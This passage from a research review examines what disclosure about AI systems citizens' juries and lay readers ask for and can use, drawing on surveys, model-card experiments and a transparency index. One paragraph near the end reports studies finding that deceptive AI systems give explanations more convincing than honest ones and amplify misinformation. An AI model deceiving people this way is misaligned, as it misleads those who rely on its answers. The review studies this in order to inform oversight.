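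Some of these demands closely match weaknesses that jurors had read about. The booklet mentioned the company's part in the research on the eye-screening machine, and warned that no clinical trial had shown that systems like Sybil work properly on Australian patients. Witnesses discussed similar points, so recommendations can't be traced to particular pages, but the concrete examples may have helped jurors make specific demands.

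The jury also recommended that health services consider free and open-source software, partly so that the technology would be "transparent in its inner workings". This is the clearest case of a panel asking for something close to what interpretability researchers study. But the jurors also cited public ownership, lower costs and avoiding monopolies, and they worded the recommendation mildly ("encourage and consider"). Open code wouldn't explain what a neural network has learned, so it might satisfy the jurors' wish for public control better than their wish to understand the technology.

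The Brussels jurors also wanted access to the algorithms, "in common language", so that people could audit them. They said the system must not cut off anyone's electricity until someone had confirmed the situation, and that it must take users' objections into account. An objection is only useful if the household knows the reason for the decision, so taking objections into account requires giving an explanation, though the jurors didn't describe it that way.

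*Citizens' jury recommends transparency and patient choice around AI use* (Ryan, 2025), from Ireland, gives transparency and patients' right to choose equal prominence. Saintraint lists transparency beside data security and staff training but doesn't specify who should publish what, so a health minister could agree to it and do almost nothing.

The Swiss assembly made the most unusual proposal, a label for human-made work, backed by a tamper-proof digital signature. Most labelling proposals would mark AI output instead. The advantage of labelling human work is that honest creators have a reason to apply for the label, whereas people who use AI to deceive have a strong reason to leave an AI label off. But a patient would learn nothing about a diagnostic system from the Swiss label.

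The table compares the five cases.

| Panel | Systems that members considered | Main requests | Disclosure recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry and Manchester, 2019 | Three invented systems with fixed accuracy | Accuracy in medicine; more explanation in hiring and criminal justice | Explanations for people affected, depending on the setting; public education |
| Australia, 2023 | Four real systems, one with accuracy figures | Charter, independent board, continuing evaluation | Purpose, performance, training data and flaws to the regulator; reports of harm |
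| Ireland, 2024 | No product named in Saintraint's account | Regulator, national strategy, human oversight | Transparency in general terms |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | AI in general | Federal office, audit body, help for workers | Label for human work; label for good practice |
| Brussels | One imaginary system with no technical details | Fairness, solidarity, safety and other principles | Algorithms open to audit, in common language |

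Most of this disclosure would go to regulators, auditors or the people affected by a decision. Few of the recommendations would directly help another citizen panel, although two come close. The Australian jurors wanted to educate the public partly so that people could hold regulators to account, and the Swiss members suggested that citizens help assess, through audits and further assemblies, how the government carries out its AI strategy. Citizens can't do either if the information is kept in a regulator's confidential files.

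### Verdicts on AI in general

None of these panels used a product's own documentation to decide whether a particular organisation should use it. The Australian jury came closest, but it had the researchers' summaries of the four systems and treated those systems as examples. The others considered invented systems or AI as a whole. Juries run by the RSA, a British charity, did the same, using "immersive scenarios" on subjects such as police stop-and-search, according to its *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*.

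Organisers have good reasons to invent a system. They can change one feature at a time, which is how the 2019 juries found that people want different things in hospitals and in job applications. No company's reputation is at stake, and the results don't go out of date when a product does. A general question also suits a government about to write a law.

The drawback is that members get no practice at the hardest part of a deployment decision, working out how far to trust the evidence. The organisers decide how accurate an invented system is, so members don't have to ask who ran the tests, what the tests left out or whether the results apply locally, as they would with a real one. A hospital therefore can't infer from the 2019 juries whether citizens would read a developer's test report or how well they would assess it.

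A later panel can still use general recommendations to decide what to look for. The Australian jury recommended that regulators approve an AI system only if it performs at least as well as current standard practice. This is hard to check for the eye-screening machine in the jurors' own booklet, because the 87% and 91% figures measure how often the machine agrees with a human specialist. Every disagreement counts as an error by the machine, so the figures could not show that it was better than the specialist even if it was.

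The answer also depends on current practice. In a city clinic, that might be an examination by a specialist, and a machine that misses 13 of every 100 people the specialist would refer looks worse. In a remote town where many people with diabetes skip their eye checks, the same machine could find disease that nobody is looking for. A panel would need to know how many people in each place get their eyes checked now, and no document about the model would include that because it is a fact about the health service.

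## What people say should be disclosed

Some researchers have given people a list of kinds of information and asked them to choose or rank what they want disclosed. The results look contradictory. In a European survey on synthetic biology, people most often wanted to know about risks, but participants in British workshops on public-sector algorithms ended up ranking risks seventh out of ten. Chatbot users with a health question most often chose the sources behind the answer. Differences in the technologies and the wording explain some of this, but people were also in different positions when they answered.

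### Three roles

An optometrist who operates the eye-screening machine is a user and has to decide whether to rely on its result. The patient is an affected person, who may never use the machine but has to live with the result. A member of a citizen panel decides for other people, most of whom they will never meet.

| Role | What the person has to decide | Information that helps most |
|---|---|---|
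| User | Whether to rely on this output | How sure the system is, what it based the answer on, what it can't do |
| Affected person | Whether to accept a result, question it or appeal | That a machine was involved, the reasons, whom to contact, what happens to personal data |
| Citizen deciding for others | Whether anyone should use the system, and on what terms | Results compared with the alternatives, who gains and loses, cost, who answers for harm |

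The same person can hold all three roles in one month, and studies often mix them. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) examined who uses the Dutch government's public register of its algorithms. Only four of its 43 interviews were with citizens. The researchers noticed that citizens and professionals wanted different things, but analysed all the answers together because the professionals had also answered as citizens.

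### Voters before a referendum

The clearest example of people answering as citizens deciding for others is a survey of 30,800 people in 32 countries, reported in the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*. One topic was synthetic biology, which aims to construct completely new organisms. In the EU, 83% of people had never heard of it. Interviewers described it briefly, then asked half the sample to imagine a referendum on it and pick, from a list of seven issues, the three they would most want to know more about before voting. The table covers the 84% in the EU who chose three.

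| Issue | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Possible risks | 73% |
| Claimed benefits | 61% |
| Who will benefit and who will bear the risks | 47% |
| Scientific processes and techniques | 37% |
| What is being done to regulate and control it | 34% |
| Who is funding the research, and why | 28% |
| What is being done about social and ethical issues | 19% |

If people had picked at random, each issue would have been chosen about 43% of the time. Risks and benefits were clearly above that level, the question of who bears the risks and who gets the benefits was slightly above it, and the other four issues were below it.

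In the synthetic biology survey, more people wanted to know about the science than about regulation or funding, probably because most had only just heard of the field. In the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, Estonia and Slovenia, more than half wanted to know about the science. Panels on genetically modified food, by contrast, mostly asked about things other than how scientists modify genes.

Only 16% of respondents chose the three most popular issues together, although no other combination was more common. Most respondents had asked for something that a leaflet limited to those three would have left out.

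The list did not include alternatives to synthetic biology, or who would pay for any harm it caused. Hardly anyone named an issue of their own, but people seldom volunteer an answer that an interviewer hasn't suggested. The low score for social and ethical issues is also hard to interpret, because someone who objects to making new forms of life may not need more information about how officials are dealing with that objection.

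### People affected by public algorithms

BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes workshops for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. The researchers recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds and attitudes to technology, and 32 completed the four weeks of online work. Participants considered three uses of algorithms: scoring video interviews for a public-sector job, deciding where to send police officers, and checking number plates in a car park.

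In the first phase, participants gave their immediate reactions to one of these uses. In the second, they discussed and ranked nine categories of information, which the researchers had drawn up after talking to officials and reviewing standards in other countries. In the third, they helped design notices for all three uses.

They settled on tiered disclosure. Tier one reaches people before or as they encounter the algorithm, for example on a sign at the car park or in the job advertisement. It states, in order, what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it, and how to find out more or ask a question. Tier two is a fuller account. The table gives the researchers' final order for its categories and the order in which participants individually ranked them during the second phase.

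| Tier two category | What it covers | Final place, of 10 | Individual ranking, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | When the algorithm is used, how it works, how staff use the result | 1 | 1 |
| Purpose | Why the organisation uses it, what else it considered | 2 | 2 |
| Contact | Whom to ask, how to appeal | 3 | 6 |
| Data privacy | What happens to personal data | 4 | Not listed |
| Data sets | Data used to train and run the algorithm | 5 | 5 |
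| Human oversight | Who is responsible, who steps in | 6 | 7 |
| Risks | Possible problems and bias, and the response to them | 7 | 3 |
| Impact | Which groups it affects | 8 | 4 |
| Commercial information and third parties | Who built it, the cost and the contract | 9 | 9 |
| Technicalities | Accuracy and failure rates, frequency of checks, time in use | 10 | 8 |

Participants ranked technical detail last, although they had earlier asked, without prompting, for evidence from pilot studies that the algorithms worked. The examples under "technicalities" were accuracy, failure rates and checks, which also concern whether an algorithm works. Participants might have ranked the category much higher if its heading had been "Does it work?" instead of "What are the technical details of the algorithm?"

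In the top category, "How does the algorithm work?", participants wanted a short, simple summary of the algorithm's role. This is very different from the detailed account of a model's internal computations that mechanistic interpretability tries to provide.

Risks fell from third place to seventh. Some participants thought that publishing them would only make people anxious, and one preferred not to know "because it's going to happen anyway". That is understandable in someone reading a notice about a system that is already running, but a panel can still stop the system, so it needs to know the risks early. For the same reason, it needs to know the alternatives early, although participants found these less relevant than the other details under "purpose".

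Participants wanted every category of information to be public somewhere, though they had some worries about helping criminals get around the police system. They expected to look at the information only if they had a problem, and counted on experts, such as journalists and researchers, to go through it and warn the public about problems. This reliance grew during the project. In the second phase, about 22 of 32 people said that information for citizens about decisions that affect them directly mattered most, and only three chose detailed information for experts, journalists and charities. Later, while designing the notices, some participants realised they were unlikely to read much themselves and began to think that experts' access was more important.

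People who read a finished register entry ask for more specific things. *Transparante Algoritmen bij Justid* (Vos-Goedhart, 2023) reports on ten people who read what a Dutch justice agency had published about two of its algorithms. One of these helps send notices when someone's detention or leave ends. Participants asked what happens after a mistake, whether an independent body had examined the algorithm, and whether the official in the process could change a result or only approve or reject it. They saw the text as a justification for using algorithms rather than an answer to citizens' questions.

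The Dutch panel thought that seeing which data the algorithm uses would build more trust than seeing full technical details. Its members also wanted to see experts' verdicts, for example from the ombudsman or the national audit office. The panel had ten members, some with technical or policy backgrounds, so it can't represent the Netherlands, but its questions were similar to those the Australian jurors asked about medical AI.

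### People using chatbots

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a study of generative AI, such as chatbots. Only 28% of end-users said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

Respondents rated the importance of 13 transparency features and reported whether an AI tool they used had each one. To calculate the gap for a feature, the researchers converted its average importance to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of people who said their tool had it. For example, if a feature scores 80 for importance and 25% of people say their tool has it, the gap is 55.

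Confidence tags, which show how sure the system is of its answer, had a gap of that size for end-users, 29 for builders and 30 for policymakers. Information about training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything) also had some of the largest gaps in all three groups. Across all 13 features, the average gap was about 35 points for end-users, under 20 for builders and just over 20 for policymakers.

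These figures are rough because they subtract a share of people from a rating. They also measure what people have noticed. The researchers left out "don't know" answers, and 121 of the 400 respondents could not say whether independent audits were available. Only 32% of end-users had heard of model cards, so some of the information they missed may have been in documents they had never seen.

Respondents' priorities changed with the task. They all picked the three features that would be most useful for a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole, and end-users then did the same for an answer about the causes of a long headache. The share who picked a statement of what the system should and shouldn't be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Sources (74%) and a plain explanation (66%) were still the most popular choices for the headache, while only 4% picked independent audits.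 People's interest in seeing system prompts may also depend on the stakes. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), 67.9% of participants definitely wanted some transparency about them, and 21.1% said it depended, often on how sensitive the task was.

The builders' task, choosing a model for their company's chatbot, was the most like a panel's. The share who picked at least one governance feature, such as an audit, an evaluation report or information about training data, rose from 56% to 77%. Part of this rise may have come from the questionnaire, which left two other options, the AI label and the system prompts, out of the builders' scenario. But a rise makes sense, because someone choosing a system wants to know about its record, while someone with a headache wants to know whether to believe one answer. The low share who picked audits for the headache answer (4%) is therefore not a reason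 to leave audits out of a panel's briefing.

### A hospital's mixed panel

Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, chose participants from several roles. They held six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, each with 20 to 29 people. Of the 31 people first selected, 11 were health professionals and only six were patients, carers or parents.

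The first workshop was an open discussion, so that participants could raise their own concerns before seeing a list. In the second, they sorted indicators of transparency into essential, useful and accessory. The organisers had taken the indicators from a Swiss government standard, the EU's AI Act and an index that scores AI developers. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much transparency they would need to accept AI in five situations, ranging from a chatbot that informs patients to a system that recommends treatment. They repeated the ratings in the fourth, after a briefing on ways of explaining AI. They then questioned lawyers, and finally judged practical proposals. The process produced 20 indicators, including data confidentiality and patient consent, which the organisers added at the end because participants kept raising them.

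The table shows 11 of the 18 indicators that participants sorted, with their average ratings after the briefing.

| Indicator | Called it essential | Transparency needed (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of a decision | 84% | 8.2 |
| How confident the model is | 68% | 8.7 |
| The factors that determined a result | 68% | 8.6 |
| Training data | 68% | 7.6 |
| Notice that AI is in use | 60% | 8.2 |
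| Access to a human contact | 56% | 7.4 |
| Independent audits | 52% | 7.6 |
| Reports on performance and bias | 32% | 8.1 |
| How the model works in general | 24% | 7.1 |
| Effects on society | 12% | 6.2 |
| Environmental cost of training | 4% | 3.9 |

People who discuss disclosure often end up asking for something they can do about a bad decision. Human review, the clear first choice, is a remedy rather than information. A patient could receive a perfect account of the system and still have no way to get a doctor to look at the case again. The British participants moved contact details up to third place for a similar reason.

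Reports on performance and bias tied for 13th when participants sorted the indicators, but ranked fifth when participants considered particular uses. Participants answered different questions in the two exercises, and attendance varied. Still, the difference in rank, like the British requests for pilot studies, suggests that people care more about test results when they picture someone relying on the system.

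Environmental impact came last. Hospital staff may understandably prioritize the patient in front of them, but a panel advising a whole health service has reason to consider energy use.

Participants wanted more transparency when the AI had more influence on care. Their average rating rose from 6.5 for the patient chatbot to 7.7 for treatment advice. The briefing on explaining AI changed the average rating for each situation by at most a quarter of a point, far less than participants' ratings differed from one another. The briefing took 20 minutes at most, so a longer course might have had more effect.

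### Wanting information and using it

Survey respondents can rate every kind of information as important without giving anything up. In Smith and colleagues' survey, all 13 features averaged at least 3.97 out of 5 in every group, so the ratings are little help in choosing what to include in a four-page document. The referendum question was more helpful because respondents could choose only three issues. But they didn't have to read about the issues they chose, so their choices don't show whether they would.

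A study can also create the interest it measures. BritainThinks' participants barely knew that public bodies used algorithms before the researchers paid them to discuss the subject. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), from Pennsylvania, 73% of respondents were concerned about a lack of transparency, but they were agreeing with a ready-made statement about "black boxes", so we can't tell how many would have raised the matter themselves.

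People's predictions about their own behaviour are unreliable too. The British participants generally expected to look things up only if they had a problem. But three of the four people BritainThinks profiles individually rated their likelihood of looking for more information at four or five out of five. Researchers would get better evidence by recording who opens a document, what they read and whether it affects their decision. They would have to test separately whether readers understood it.

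Experts who read disclosures on the public's behalf may not find them very useful. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on public registers of government algorithms, including the UK's recording standard. It cites a Dutch study in which oversight bodies and campaign groups, who might read register entries for everyone else, found the information of limited use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) also identifies a role for third parties who act for those affected, but reports no settled view on how much detail a register should give them.

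A document can be worth publishing even if few people read it. For example, a driver may need the appeal rules for parking fines only once, after an unfair fine. People's reluctance to read at home is also a poor guide to what panel members will do with days set aside for reading. Organisers can use these rankings to check that a briefing covers what people commonly ask for, but they shouldn't use them to decide what to cut, because anyone following the British ranking would cut the error rate first.

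## Experiments on documents written for non-experts

People can rank kinds of information without having to use them, so a harder test is to give people a document about an AI system and see what they can do with it. In the experiment closest to a citizen panel's work, participants had to argue for or against a proposed system after reading either a one-page card or a full report.

### A one-page card against a full report

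Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed the card in *Impact Assessment Card* after three focus groups with 12 people, who included AI developers, compliance experts and ordinary people. The top of the card gives the system's name and purpose, who runs it, whom it affects, and its risk level under the EU's AI Act. The middle lists benefits and risks, with boxes to show which groups each one affects, and puts proposed ways to reduce each risk beside it. This part also lists the data the system collects and the accuracy of its models. The bottom explains how to report a problem and gives the responsible company's address and any certificates. A QR code links to the full report.

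The researchers recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public who matched the population by age, sex and race. They invented two supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. Each participant read the card for one system and the full report for the other. The report covered the same subjects as the card in more words.

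After each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee on whether to adopt the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation using it, either to ask for the system's removal or to thank the organisation.

Two of the paper's authors scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. An email that could have been about any AI system scored 1. To score 3, a writer had to describe the system's use, make a clear recommendation, and mention at least two risks and two ways of reducing them. The times in the table cover both reading and writing.

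| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Arguments with report | Arguments with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 2.61 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 2.95 | 3.26 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 1.57 | 2.34 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

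All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Members of the public who had the card outscored compliance experts who had the report, although the two groups' tasks differed slightly. The public liked the card most but gained least from it. Their average score rose by about 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 for developers, so people's preferences were a poor guide to how much a document helped them.

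The scores measure how much relevant material people included in an email, but not whether it was correct, because the scoring rules had no separate mark for accuracy. The card also puts risks and safeguards side by side, which makes it easy to copy out two of each. Some participants did much more than copy. One top-scoring writer opposed the face-recognition checkout, told the committee to "judge the system by what happens when it fails", and argued that security patches were not enough to protect such sensitive data.

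Emails for and against the systems got almost identical average scores, even though the scoring rules might seem unfair to people who think no safeguard would be good enough. Those people had to discuss safeguards to score well.

The raters agreed on 85% of their scores, but they were testing their own team's design and may sometimes have recognised the card's phrases in an email. The experiment also changed the length, layout and wording at once, so it can't show which change helped. Participants were doing a short paid task online, which gave them little reason to work through a dense report. Jurors with several days might learn much more from such a report.

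Some participants thought the card had too little information. A developer suspected that something was missing from "the big picture", and a member of the public complained that a filled-in box was no use without an explanation. Bogucka and colleagues later added a severity rating for each risk but didn't test the new version. They don't think a card can replace a detailed report. The card also has no section on cost or on other ways of achieving the same goal, so a panel would need to get that information elsewhere.

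Shortening a document can affect trust as well as understanding. Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues, who gave non-experts shorter and longer versions of a model card. People thought the longer versions were harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. This loss of trust is a disadvantage only if the AI deserves the extra trust, and readers may reasonably be wary of a company that tells them very little.

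### Tables of errors

A panel that receives error rates still has to read them correctly. Developers often present a model's errors in a table called a confusion matrix. For a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, a "true positive" is someone labelled high risk who did reoffend, and a "false positive" is someone labelled high risk who didn't. A "true negative" is someone labelled low risk who didn't reoffend, and a "false negative" is someone labelled low risk who did.

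Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, showed lay people a confusion matrix. All seven people they interviewed and 98% of the 102 they surveyed had trouble with the terms. One participant asked whether "positive" meant "high risk" or "re-offended", and another thought whoever chose to present the data this way should be fired.

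The researchers then tested five versions on 483 people. One kept the standard terms. The other four used plain labels, such as "labeled high risk", in a table, a tree diagram, a bar chart or a flow chart. Each person saw one version and answered 11 questions while looking at it.

| Version | Correct answers, out of 11 | "Easy to understand", out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Table with standard terms | 6.65 | 2.91 |
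| Table with plain labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plain labels, which cost nothing to add, made the biggest difference. Among the versions with plain labels, only the flow chart clearly beat the table overall. Its readers did not find it any easier, perhaps because they weren't used to it. An organiser who had only asked people which version was clearest would therefore have had no reason to choose the flow chart, even though it worked best.

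The three hardest questions were about new defendants. One was how likely the system was to label someone who would not reoffend as high risk. Even with the flow chart, people got only about two of the three right. This is worrying for panels, which have to think about people a system has not judged yet.

Readers also had to distinguish two similar-sounding percentages: the share of non-reoffenders whom the system had labelled high risk, and the share of people labelled high risk who did not reoffend. With the eye-screening machine, a juror who confuses the share of healthy people it flags with the share of flagged people who are healthy could likewise badly misjudge how many patients would see a specialist unnecessarily. Natural frequencies can make the difference easier to see.

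Plain labels can also hide what the data measured. The data came from COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, and "re-offended" meant that the police had arrested the person for another crime within two years. This differs from committing another crime, because some people are never caught and the police sometimes arrest the wrong person. The "high risk" label also included everyone COMPAS rated medium risk. A panel would need a sentence under the table to explain both points.

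### Letting readers try the model

People may read a model card and still not understand what the model does, which is more basic than knowing its error rates. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The analysts read the standard documentation for a model that judges whether text expresses positive or negative feelings. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the dataset for the model. This was partly because the information was split between two cards, one for the original model and one for the version adapted to this task.

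The analysts then tried an interactive card, which the researchers had designed after interviewing ten experts. It began with a short summary and explained its terms. Readers could type in their own sentences, see the model's output and dispute it. They could also check how well the model worked on particular kinds of text, such as sentences mentioning race or gender, and the card displayed a warning when a result rested on too few examples. This warning matters because one expert in the earlier interviews had thought the model did well for a particular group, then reconsidered after noticing how small the sample was.

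Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the new card easier to read and understand. All the analysts saw the standard card first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Many of the useful additions, such as the summary, definitions and warnings, would also work in print.

Neither card helped much with ethics and safety. One analyst asked how anyone could know which uses were "unintended". Another took "bias" to mean a statistical fault in the model and missed that it could also mean discrimination. Two worried that more guidance on ethics would give people a false sense of security.

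A panel could benefit from trying a system. The Australian jurors who wanted to watch a diagnostic system in use seem to have realised this. Trying a system can reveal a kind of mistake that the documentation doesn't mention. But jurors can't learn how often the model is wrong from ten sentences made up on the spot, and a memorable failure might influence them more than a test on thousands of cases. Organisers could let jurors try the system and then show them the test results for similar cases.

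### Asking a chatbot about the rules

Jurors could also ask a chatbot questions about the documents. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tool for laws, bills and government strategies on AI. Users can find a document, ask questions about it, open the passage behind each answer and draft changes. They can also choose a "lens", such as civilian, policymaker or AI developer, to see the document from that point of view.

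In the user study, 24 people aged 18 to 24 each worked on two bills they knew almost nothing about. One was a New York law on software that helps public bodies make employment decisions, and the other was a North Carolina proposal on chatbots that handle health information. For each bill, participants read the text for three minutes, used the chatbot for nine, and then answered questions aloud with the chatbot hidden. They had the lenses for only one bill.

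When the researchers asked what should change, participants mostly wanted to know how the rules would work in practice. One noticed that the North Carolina bill set a 60-day retention period for some data and asked what would happen to the data afterwards. Others asked how licensing would work, which employers the New York law covered and who would check that they obeyed it. Lay panels on genetically modified food asked similar questions about control. A short document about an AI system could easily leave such questions unanswered.

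But the tool also influenced what people asked. The participant who raised the 60-day period had clicked on a question the chatbot suggested. Most participants preferred having the lenses, which helped them consider more issues, but one thought that sorting issues into ready-made "buckets" could restrict people's thinking.

Participants also trusted the citations without using them much. One praised them as a way to "cross-check" the answers, but admitted to not having checked any. In a separate test on 356 questions about AI rules, the tool's top 15 search results contained on average 83% of the relevant passages. A reader who never opens the source is unlikely to notice when an answer leaves something out. A panel could ask two members to check the passages behind any answer it wants to rely on.

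Participants had the chatbot for both bills, so the study can't show whether they understood the bills better than they would have by reading alone. They were also young and mostly frequent users of generative AI, unlike many members of a citizen panel.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

A citation that nobody opens can raise readers' trust without improving their understanding, and so can an explanation. In experiments by Ellen Langer and colleagues in the 1970s, people accepted a small inconvenience when given a reason that explained nothing. Langer's team suggested that people consider a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

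Researchers call such explanations "placebic", after the placebo. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested them on 30 people using software that recommended food. Some people got a real explanation, some a placebic one and some none. The placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, though the experiment was very small.

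Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, also measured what people learned. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to claim Social Security, the American state pension. During ten practice problems, one group got useful explanations of the correct answers, another got explanations that added nothing, and a third got no explanations. Everyone then solved ten more problems without help.

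People who received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who received empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the difference. People who received useful explanations also earned larger accuracy bonuses than those who received none, although the difference in average error between those two groups could have been due to chance.

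Shymanski and colleagues also review an experiment in which people given inadequate explanations of a system thought they understood it, then lowered their estimate of their understanding after a test. Organisers could have jurors try to answer a few factual questions before saying whether the briefing was clear, which would probably make their judgement of its clarity more accurate.

Irrelevant detail about how something works can have a similar effect to an empty explanation. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an added sentence about the brain that was irrelevant to the logic. Non-experts found the explanations, especially the bad ones, more satisfying when they included the brain science, but experts did not. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in 2015, and a year later Emily Hopkins,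 Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that it extended to other sciences when the irrelevant detail came from a more fundamental field.

Although these experiments were not about AI, describing what the eye-screening model's later layers detect could similarly make the claim that the model prevents blindness sound better supported. A witness who presents an interpretability finding should therefore say which claim the finding supports.

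Language models can fluently explain almost anything, including wrong answers. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) warns that such systems can amplify belief in misinformation. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system for a task whose answers they could hardly judge themselves. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system more than those who saw only its predictions.

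Other experiments found that explanations left trust unchanged or reduced it. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people distrusted a very inaccurate system whatever explanation it gave, and adding explanations to a very accurate one lowered trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People given bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people given none, and participants tended to rely on their own intuition.

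Even genuine explanations have mixed effects on trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations raised trust whether they came as rules, pictures or ordinary language. But in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations lowered trust in a trustworthy system compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Shorter explanations of why the system chose one action over another led to more trust than the full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them.

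The results may conflict because people are harder to fool when they can judge the answers for themselves. Most people have an opinion about a Eurovision song, and anyone can see that a very inaccurate system keeps making mistakes. Jurors considering the eye-screening machine are in a weaker position because they can't tell from a photograph whether a retina is diseased. But they have time, a serious decision to make and experts to question, which should make them examine an empty explanation more closely.

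Who gives the explanation may matter too. Shymanski and colleagues describe two studies in which empty explanations made decisions seem more certain or less biased when people thought a human had made them, but not when they thought a machine had. If that holds for panels, a confident human witness might pose a greater risk than a chatbot.

Trust is the wrong measure of a briefing document, because a good document should lower people's trust in an unreliable system. A more suitable standard is how closely people's choices match those a perfectly rational person would make from the same information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) use this standard in an experiment on a simulated market for AI products, varying the number of poor systems and how much sellers must disclose.

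### What might change in a group

These experiments show that plain labels help individuals read error figures and that a well-designed card helps them put together an argument. Participants in every experiment read and answered alone, so the results don't show how a group would use the same documents.

Discussion could make a poor document less harmful. If most jurors misread a table, one who reads it correctly can explain it to the others. But discussion could also spread a mistake, if the most confident juror has confused the two percentages and nobody objects. Shen and colleagues' participants had the figures in front of them, whereas a juror might hear an error rate on the first day and have to remember it when voting on the last day.

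A group might also cope better with a short document, since members can ask a witness about anything it leaves out, provided they notice the omission. The French and Swiss panels on genetically modified food spent days with experts and still didn't compare the crops with other ways of producing food. If thirty people read the same card, they may all overlook the same missing subject.

Researchers could give some groups the card, some the full report and some both, and ask them all to consider the same system. Every member would take a short factual test before and after the discussion, and the researchers would check the transcripts for how often people used the facts correctly and whether anyone corrected a mistake. The experiment would need many groups, so full citizens' juries would be too expensive, but groups of five or six people meeting for an afternoon would be a good start.

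## What developers and governments now publish

The one-page card that helped people argue about supermarket cameras described hypothetical systems that researchers had made up. A panel considering a real product has to start with whatever the developer or a public body has published. For the best-known AI models, this material can run to hundreds of pages, but little of it covers what lay panels on gene technology asked about most.

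### How much AI companies disclose

The most detailed audit covers foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, such as running a chatbot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and electricity. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. Seven companies described their own practices, and the researchers searched public sources for the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89% of the scores, and the companies could then object to their scores.

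The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average transparency score of 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024 but four points higher than in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The change was probably smaller than the 17-point drop suggests. The researchers had rewritten the list of indicators. Of these, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and several of the others were stricter. The researchers also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Seven of the nine companies they scored in both years did worse, but the harder list applied to them too.

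Better evidence of a decline comes from facts that companies have stopped publishing. In 2024 OpenAI named the company whose computers it used, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. Neither did so in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's account of how its staff and software catch people who misuse its models was much sparser in 2025 than before. A citizen panel would have little use for the first two facts but might miss the fuller account, because lay panels often ask who enforces the rules.

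A panel can learn more from the counts for single indicators than from the averages. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model can do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released it. Three showed how well their safeguards worked. Two published the code and questions that outsiders would need to repeat the ability tests. No company adequately disclosed how much of the test material had also been in the training data. A model can do well on questions it was trained on, just as a pupil can on an exam paper they have already seen.

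Even a published figure may be useless to a lay reader. For the indicator on risk tests, IBM listed scores for seven kinds of harm, including 0.81 for leaking personal information, and noted that a high score is good. A patient can't tell from that score how often the model would reveal someone's records. The first two editions of the index considered whether lay people could follow a company's account of its risks, but the 2025 edition has no separate indicator for that.

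Published information can also be hard to find. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, Wan and colleagues compared their own search with one by an AI agent. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked. It missed information they had found for an average of eight, and some of what it returned only looked relevant, so experts still had to check it. Jurors searching at home will probably overlook more than these specialists did after weeks of work.

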